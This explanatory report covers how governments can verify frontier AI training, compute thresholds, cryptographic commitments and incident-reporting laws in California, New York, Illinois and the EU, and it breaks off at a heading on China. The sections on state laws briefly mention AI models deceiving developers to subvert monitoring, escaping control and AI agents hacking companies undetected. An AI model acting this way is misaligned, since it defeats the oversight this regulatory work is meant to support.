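# How much visibility into model development regulators can get without seeing weights or data

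## What does a regulator want to see, and what does a developer want to protect?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence want to know how developers build the most capable models, including how much computing power they use, what data the models learn from, how they test the models and what goes wrong along the way. Nearly all of this information starts out inside the company. The training data rarely leaves it, and neither do the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. How much a government can learn while the data and weights stay with the developer depends on what records training leaves behind and on how strictly one defines "seeing".

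Regulators today usually rely on developers' own reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that the EU, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives that include self-reporting, but that outside checks are still needed. Proposed checks include measuring equipment in data centres, cryptographic proofs about training, and officials who work at the company.

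### The records a training run leaves

A training run sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them using data, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Companies with closed models publish little about how they document their training runs. The clearest view comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open project in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six language models with their data, code and logs. The flagship has about 375 billion weights. The largest companies train on a bigger scale, but their runs go through much the same stages and should leave the same kinds of records.

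Developers first collect data. The K2 Team gathered web pages, mathematics, code and scientific papers, and used software to generate roughly 10 trillion more tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This stage leaves behind licences, filtering code, lists of sources and the finished dataset, which is 21.6 terabytes for K2. The developer holds nearly all of this material, though a publisher that sold it text also has a copy of the contract.

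In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Each adjustment is called a step. The K2 flagship took 450,000 steps, each on about 34 million tokens. The team changed the mix of data a little under halfway through, so even a complete list of sources would not show an outsider which data the model was trained on at each point. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The usual rule of thumb is six FLOP per active weight per token. Only about 23 billion of the flagship's weights are active for any one token, so by this rule its pretraining took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The software logs how wrong the predictions are at every step, and a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and keeps its own record of them. Other firms hold some of these records. CoreWeave,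 a cloud company, hosts the K2 logs, and any developer that rents chips leaves usage records with the company that rents them out.

The K2 software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, about every 250 steps so that the run could resume after a fault. At that rate, pretraining alone produced about 1,800 checkpoints. The team gradually deleted older ones from its own storage, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps, while a scheduled job copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud. A regulator who arrives a year later can count on finding only what the company kept under its retention policy.

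The checkpoints also don't form a single line. During the flagship's pretraining, the run went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained forward again forty times, usually after the error had suddenly jumped. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. In one bad stretch, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times. None of the chips' work on those abandoned branches is in the final model. Anyone who compares the computing a data centre delivered with the computing a model needed should therefore expect a gap, and from outside, an innocent gap looks much like one caused by a concealed run.

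Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and a shorter continuation on longer, more carefully chosen documents. The model attempts tasks such as searching for an answer, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer normally holds the tasks, the scoring programs and the transcripts of the attempts. The K2 Team trained five separate specialists this way from one checkpoint, merged them by combining their weights, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. The merge decided much of what the final model can do, but it took only a few minutes and would barely show up in records of chip use. Written arguments about risk may also become a normal record of this stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation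 before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put such an argument on file well before release.

Developers test models throughout development, which produces records of test questions, answers and scores. If a developer hired outside testers, they hold some of these records too. Companies also weigh evidence other than scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to a risk assessment.

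Before public release, only the company's staff use the model for a period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this period between research and release as a separate stage with its own monitoring. Serious failures can show up here first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. Normally only the company has the usage logs and incident reports from this period, and a regulator who considers models only from release onward will not know to ask for them.

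After a developer releases a model, more parties hold records about it. Customers see the model's answers, cloud firms that host it see its traffic, and regulators get whatever documents the law requires.

Some companies evidently could assemble all this on request. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes company-wide tools that track every training run and its full lineage, well enough that any researcher there can repeat a run. A developer like that already has the records, so oversight depends on its willingness to show them.

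### The claims a regulator may want confirmed

Six claims cover most of what governments ask about, or might:

- How large the run was. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose models, has fields for total FLOP to two significant figures, for training time in calendar days and for days of work by each type of chip. These figures constrain one another, because a chip can do only so many operations in a day. They also matter legally where a duty applies only above a compute threshold, a set number of FLOP.
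- What data went in. The form has tick-boxes for broad sources such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. One example is enough to confirm that a dataset includes something. Confirming that it leaves something out takes the whole dataset.
- Which tests the developer ran, and with what result. That includes the tests that went badly and never reached the summary.
- Whether the tested model is the one in use. As evidence of authenticity the form accepts a digital fingerprint if the developer distributes the model's files, or a web address if it sells access as a service. A web address identifies the service and leaves open which weights answer behind it.
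- What incidents occurred. Much of this evidence is in people's heads. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, would give auditors interviews with staff and information on past incidents as well as samples of training and testing logs and records of how the company allocated its computing.
- Whether other runs went unreported.

The last claim is the hardest to verify, because no document about one run can show that there was no second run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework on the difference between declared use, the computing that a developer has reported, and undeclared use, the computing that it has not. For declared use, a regulator must check that the report is accurate and that the activity complies with the rules, since a company can accurately report a dataset that contains forbidden material. For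 undeclared use, the regulator must check whether anyone ran something extra in the data centres it knows about, and whether there are data centres it does not know about.

A company that wants to cheat will target the weakest of these four checks, so the arrangement is roughly as good as that check. Excellent evidence about one training run is much less useful if nobody can account for half the company's chips, and companies ordinarily run a mixture of jobs on the same machines (the K2 cluster also ran unrelated work). Baker and colleagues aim to cover only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They argue that policing anything smaller would require inspectors to intrude on ordinary computing and measure far more precisely. A merge that takes minutes, like K2's, falls well below that threshold when considered alone.

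### Fixing a file without showing it

A developer can support several of these claims with a commitment, which takes little computation. The developer gives the regulator a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, which doesn't reveal the file but makes a later swap detectable. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of practically any length into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to construct a second file with the same string.

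Suppose a developer finishes testing a model on 1 March and sends the regulator the checkpoint's 64-character hash. In September the regulator wants to check whether the file on the company's servers is still the one that passed. A machine that both sides trust reads the file and recomputes the hash. If even one weight has changed, the hashes will differ, so the regulator can detect the change without receiving any weights.

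A match shows only that the file is the one from March. It does not show that customers' questions go to that file, or that a log was truthful, since a forged log has a fingerprint too. If a secret has only a few possible values, a regulator could fingerprint each one and compare, so a careful developer adds a long random string to the secret before fingerprinting it. More elaborate commitments let the developer reveal one small piece of a file and prove that it belongs to that file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the model's architecture is public, the developer commits to the weights and to a computation's intermediate values, and the checker examines a random sample of them.

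### Three ways of not seeing

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The final weights of the K2 flagship take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Baker and colleagues count weights and algorithms as an AI company's core intellectual property; facts about its data centres are less sensitive, because a competitor can do less with them. Data and code reveal how a model was made, and the data may also contain users' private information. The K2 Team observes that even developers who release their weights seldom publish the training data or the steps that produced it. Developers worry about both commercial rivals and foreign intelligence services, and a government office with its own copy would give them another place to steal from.

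Developers want regulators to oversee them "without seeing weights or data", but that phrase has at least three meanings, which allow very different amounts of checking.

The strictest is *no outside access*, where nobody outside the company computes anything on the weights or data. The regulator gets statements, totals and commitments, and can check whether they are consistent with one another and with outside facts such as chip purchases.

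Under *machine-only access*, a computer runs an agreed program on the secret files and releases only the result. Harack (2026) explains the appeal in *AI Verification*. Human inspectors notice and remember things around them, whereas both sides can check every byte of a program to confirm that it keeps and transmits nothing beyond what the task requires. The result still reveals some information, so Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could insist on very short outputs, such as a bare pass or fail. Ordinary testing over the internet is a weaker version of this arrangement. The company's computer runs the model and the outsider sees only the answers, but the outsider has to take the company's word for which model produced them.

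With *reading-room access*, a person examines sensitive material on company premises and takes no copy away. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes something close to this, with assessors from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) working in a secure environment on the company's site. The assessors do see sensitive material, so "without seeing" applies only to the government that later reads their conclusions.

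Which of these kinds of access a developer will accept largely determines which claims a regulator can confirm. Suppose a developer claims that a training set contains no text on a banned subject. With no outside access, the regulator has to decide whether to trust the claim. A program can search the whole set and report the result, if someone can specify exactly what to search for. A person in a reading room cannot get through trillions of tokens, but may notice a problem that no one thought to write a program for, such as a missing week of logs.

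### Regulators at home and rivals abroad

How strong the evidence has to be also depends on who is asking. A domestic regulator can compel companies to cooperate and punish them if they don't. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories agree to give documentation to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, on request and within a period the office sets. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying law by demanding information, access to models and recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. A regulator with powers like these can learn a lot from fairly weak evidence, because a false declaration exposes the company to penalties and any employee who knows the truth could report it.

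A rival state cannot fine the company or question its staff, and it has to allow for the possibility that the other government is helping to hide the violation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that verification between rivals through computing hardware would require equipment that detects tampering, joint audits for hidden backdoors and tighter control of the chip supply chain. The developer's secrets are also in more danger, because the state doing the checking may be a capable hacker. Harack thinks the protected computing built into recent AI chips is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

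Much of the technical literature, including Baker and colleagues, focuses on the case of rival states. Its standards for calling a method ready are therefore often stricter than a domestic regulator needs. This is especially true for undeclared runs, because a government has a simpler option at home. It can require companies that rent out large amounts of computing to check that a customer has notified the authorities before a big run begins.

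## What does a report of computing use reveal?

When a developer notifies a government of a large training run, the main thing it reports is the run's size in FLOP. A competitor can do little with that figure, and the developer can work it out before the run begins. With N for the number of active weights and D for the number of training tokens, the usual rule of thumb is:

C = 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations the chips perform with each active weight for each token. When the model reads a token, the chips multiply a number by each active weight and add the product to a running sum. Engineers count this as two operations, as did the US Commerce Department in a reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The training software then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the model, which takes four more operations per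 weight. One multiplication and one addition pass the error back to the previous layer, and another multiplication and addition work out how the weight should change. The formula leaves out some smaller work, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, but with the total number of weights in place of N. That is correct for the dense models the Commission has in mind, which use every weight for every token. The K2 flagship uses only a small share of its weights at a time, so the Commission's version would give a figure sixteen times too high.

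For a model with 200 billion active weights (N = 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) and 30 trillion training tokens (D = 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>), the formula gives 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 18 times the pretraining compute of the K2 flagship. The guidelines also allow an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved). At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each does 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, so it would need 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days, to train this model.

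A regulator who receives both the FLOP and the chip-days, as the EU's documentation form requires, can check one against the other. This run took about 1.04 million chip-days. If the developer had reported 2 million for the same FLOP, the implied utilisation would be about 21%, and the regulator could ask what else the chips were used for. The explanation may be innocent, such as slow software or many restarts.

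The check is loose because the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. In the example, 30% is 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

### Many models fit the same number

From 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a regulator can infer roughly what the run cost (25 million chip-hours, or $50 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour) and that few organisations could have paid for it. The regulator can't infer what the developer built. All three of these models would produce the same report:

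| Active weights | Training tokens | FLOP per token when in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 120 trillion | 1 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 200 billion | 30 trillion | 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 1 trillion | 6 trillion | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

A finished model needs only the forward pass, so using it takes two operations per active weight per token. The smallest of these models therefore needs one-twentieth as much computing to run as the largest, which matters to a government worried about how widely a model could spread. The split between weights and tokens, which a single total for computing use doesn't show, also affects how good the model is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that, at 2023 levels of computing, the largest share of the measured gains in training efficiency came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest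 came from a better balance between model size and data.

The regulator also cannot tell whether the tokens were web pages, computer code or genetic sequences. The American order of 2023 partly allowed for this by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

### The American rules, and what became of them

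President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The department sent out a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed quarterly reports. A company would have had to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The same went for any cluster of connected machines with a peak speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

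The notification was meant to prompt further questions. According to the text in the Federal Register, the department would have asked about the security of the training process, who held the weights and how the model performed in adversarial tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep confirming this for seven quarters. The department expected the requirements to apply to between zero and 15 companies.

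The example run would have fallen below both reporting thresholds. Its total computation is 36% of the threshold for a run, and its 20,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, a fifth of the threshold for a cluster.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order still set a precedent by showing that a government can administer such reporting, though nobody learned how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat. A chip export rule from the last days of the Biden administration also contained a compute threshold for models, but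 AGORA lists it as defunct (*AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> remained in use after the order ended. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes it as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both use it, and California's act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

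### The European threshold

EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The example run crosses it on the fifteenth day, so a developer that gave notice two weeks after the crossing would do so when training was more than half done. Because companies allocate chips long before they train, the Commission tells them to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also propose notification when the company commits resources to pretraining.

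The notification need only give the FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated them. A developer that wants to contest the classification has to reveal more. It carries the burden of proof, and the Commission strongly advises it to supply details such as the model's architecture, number of weights, amount of data, and actual or forecast test results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

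A developer must generally count all computing that contributed to the model's abilities. If it generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. If it merges several models, it must count the training of each, so K2's total would include the training of all five specialists. It may leave out safety tests, exploratory research, the training of auxiliary models that score answers, and the generation of synthetic data that anyone can download. It can probably also leave out branches abandoned after a rollback, though an estimate based on chip-hours would normally include them.

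*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 as planned, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission may have more models to watch than the legislators intended. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that tens of models would probably pass 10<sup>25</sup> within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the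 year. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold was still in force in September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the existing regimes.

All of these rules depend on the developer's own calculations. In the earlier survey, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check a reported figure or to confirm that a company had reported every run.

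### What cloud companies could report

The usage records that cloud companies keep for billing show which chips a customer used, for how many hours and how the machines were connected, and usually the power and network traffic as well. Egan and Heim's proposal, which Ansari describes, would require cloud companies to verify the identities of their large customers and those customers' ultimate owners, much as banks must. The cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without needing to look at the customer's data or code. The 2023 order included a narrower requirement that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

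On the example's chips, at 40% utilisation, a customer reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 7 million chip-hours. A cloud company could question a customer who reaches half that many. But it would have to guess the utilisation, and it might not know whether the customer had used the chip-hours on one model or several. Software can help separate training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

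A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies. If four companies each supplied an equal share of the example run's 25 million chip-hours, each would supply 6.25 million, and none would see the customer cross the EU's threshold. Training one model across distant data centres is slow and awkward, but a developer could more easily generate its synthetic data with one company, pretrain with another and do its reinforcement learning with a third. To catch this, a regulator would have to combine the records of all the cloud companies, including foreign ones. It would still miss any developer that owns its data centres, as several of the largest do.

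Cloud reporting is therefore most useful for checking on honest or careless customers and for finding developers the regulator doesn't know about. It works poorly against a company that plans its computing use to avoid being reported.

### Does training compute still track capability?

Lawmakers chose compute as their measure because training runs that used more of it had been producing more capable models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tested how far this holds in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed any difference between the predicted and actual scores to the individual model.

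Compute explained 80–90% of performance for the highest-scoring models, but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. The top models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed every other influence on the record scores. Among lower-scoring models, how a company trains matters much more. Even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient run of 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, far below the EU's threshold, could match an inefficient run as large as the example.

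*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) suggests that a FLOP figure is a better guide to how good a model could become than to how good it is now. Among models fresh from pretraining, larger runs quite often score worse than smaller ones, but the best score anyone has reached after further training rises steadily with pretraining compute.

This evidence mostly concerns pretraining. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × N × D, which leaves out most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, and their data stops at about the time developers began to rely heavily on that technique. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put its effort into the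 stages after pretraining. Epoch expected larger runs to return once OpenAI had learned to scale up those stages.

Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal while adding little to the total compute. Suppose the example model generates a trillion tokens of attempts at tasks and then trains on all of them. Generating them takes 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and training on them takes 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which together is about 4% of the pretraining figure and well inside the Commission's 30% margin. A regulator who saw only the total could not tell whether this stage had happened.

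Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, leaves a bigger gap. Suppose the example model generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and a new model with 20 billion active weights trains on them. Under the EU guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to generate the text (4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and to train the new model (1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>), about half the threshold in total. The developer does not have to count the 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train the example model, although much of the new model's ability comes from that run. The example model would need its own notification, but a regulator who sees only the new model's figure has no reason to look for it.

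A training report doesn't cover the computing that a model uses after training, and every regime in the comparison ignores it. At 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, the example model uses 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP on a 500-token answer and a hundred times as much if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. The longer process can solve problems that the shorter one can't. Ansari suggests that an ability which would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. Those two training figures are illustrative, not measured.

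Computing at the time of use may come to matter more than reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from test results for OpenAI's reasoning models that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use. If developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning anyway, it will eventually become large enough to show in the totals they report, but regulators will learn less and less from those totals if developers rely on longer reasoning, as Ord expects.

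### A first filter, by model or by company

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy". They argue that a government needs some easy way to decide whom to question, and that tests of a model's abilities can't be run before the model exists. Developers know in advance how many FLOP a training run will use, and the figure is hard to misunderstand. Belfield adds that a high threshold exempts nearly all developers, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the more general point that any useful threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a government can measure.

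Critics such as Hooker, whose argument Ansari summarises, reply that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base law on. This objection is strong against using compute as the only test, but weaker against the EU's version, where a developer can argue that its model should not be covered and the Commission can include a smaller model if it has some other way of learning about it.

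The choice of threshold is harder to defend. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four name a threshold, and the level at which they would ban a training run outright ranges from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, at which rate it would grow from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 20 months. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it regularly. The example run would then not have to be reported in Europe, just as it would not have been in the United States.

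A government could instead attach duties to companies, chosen by their revenue or their spending on AI research. These duties would cover everything a company builds, including small distilled models and models that only its staff use. A regulator that tracked OpenAI model by model would have seen training compute fall with GPT-5, and could have missed the rise in the company's spending on computing for research and development, which Epoch AI estimates went from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

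A company test can miss a newcomer with one very large run and no revenue, and a spending test requires the regulator to trust the company's accounts instead of its FLOP count. California combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Its law covers developers that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it places the heaviest duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

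A company-wide total would also help a regulator detect unreported runs, because the regulator could compare it with the chips the company is known to own or rent. The example run used 20,000 chips for 52 days. If the developer had those chips all year, a report on that run alone would not show how they were used on the other 313 days.

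## What must developers already tell governments?

Several laws now require developers to report more than the size of a training run. Developers must also describe how they manage risks, summarise their tests and report certain accidents. They usually write these reports themselves, and officials often have no routine way to check them.

### California's published plans and confidential reports

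The first of the American state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in 2026. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

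A developer above the law's revenue threshold must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses these risks, when it brings in outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages models that only its staff use. It must then follow the framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The company decides how demanding the framework is. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

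Developers also publish a transparency report with each new model. Most of the required contents are basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. SB 53 does not require the report to include the training run's FLOP, the chips used or the number of other runs. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data.

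Developers may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act has no procedure for routinely giving the state that text, though the Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation.

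Two other kinds of document go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This is the only regular report in the act about models the public has never seen. The other is a report of any "critical safety incident", which the act limits to four types:

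- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

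The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a report can come long after the incident. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances undetected for months. An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved, and the developer does not have to attach logs.

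The office must review these reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect the model or the company's records. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The main reason to believe a filing is that the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions to enforce the law.

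The act's whistleblower provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Developers may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates.

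SB 53's new whistleblower protection probably doesn't cover an engineer who schedules jobs on the chips and notices a huge undisclosed training run. California's general whistleblower law still covers her if she reports a violation of the law, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report training runs, so there may be no violation to report.

### Faster reports in New York, audits in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the negotiated amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the definition of catastrophic risk and the required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's.

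New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in speed, since developers will have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The reports will be no more detailed than California's, because according to IRMI they must cover the same four items. They will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that large developers must file a statement of their identity and ownership before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the department's costs. This gives the office a register of companies and a budget, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections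 of earlier drafts.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can show that it broke its commitments, but a company that keeps weak commitments will still pass.

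The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends all three states' emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against letting someone check what companies disclose, since an inspector's right to see a log doesn't go out of date when the models change.

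### What the European Commission can demand

European law gives the regulator the widest access. The AI Office can request technical documentation, and developers must also publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template, developers list the largest web domains they scraped, which for a big company means the top 10% by volume of content. Publishers can check whether their own sites are listed, but nobody outside the company can tell from the list whether it is complete.

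The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice (2025) adds duties for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their safety framework, normally unredacted, within five business days of adopting the framework. By the time a model goes on the market, they also supply a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. Five samples show an official what kind of task the test involves and whether the scoring looks sensible, but they can't confirm the overall score. The company also draws the samples itself.

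When a model's involvement leads to a serious incident, the code also requires a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to property. The cybersecurity category is broader than anything in California's list because it doesn't require a death.

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act (2024) allow the Commission to obtain more information than companies volunteer. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that a developer must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline for each request, and it can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company before sending a request.

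If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can require access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

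Source code is different from weights and data. An official who reads the training programs can see which filters the developer wrote and what the scoring programs reward. To establish that those programs produced a particular model, the official would also need logs, checkpoints or a chance to run the code. The wording may also let officials examine the weights on company premises, though a developer would have reason to contest that.

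Neither article requires the Commission to announce a request, and officials must protect trade secrets under the Act. An inquiry opened since enforcement began in August could therefore run for some time before outsiders heard of it.

| Law | Start | First incident report due | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No routine check |
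| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No audit duty |
| Illinois | January 2027; audits January 2028 | 72 hours in the bill | Annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code | Commission can demand records and evaluate models |

### China's checks before release

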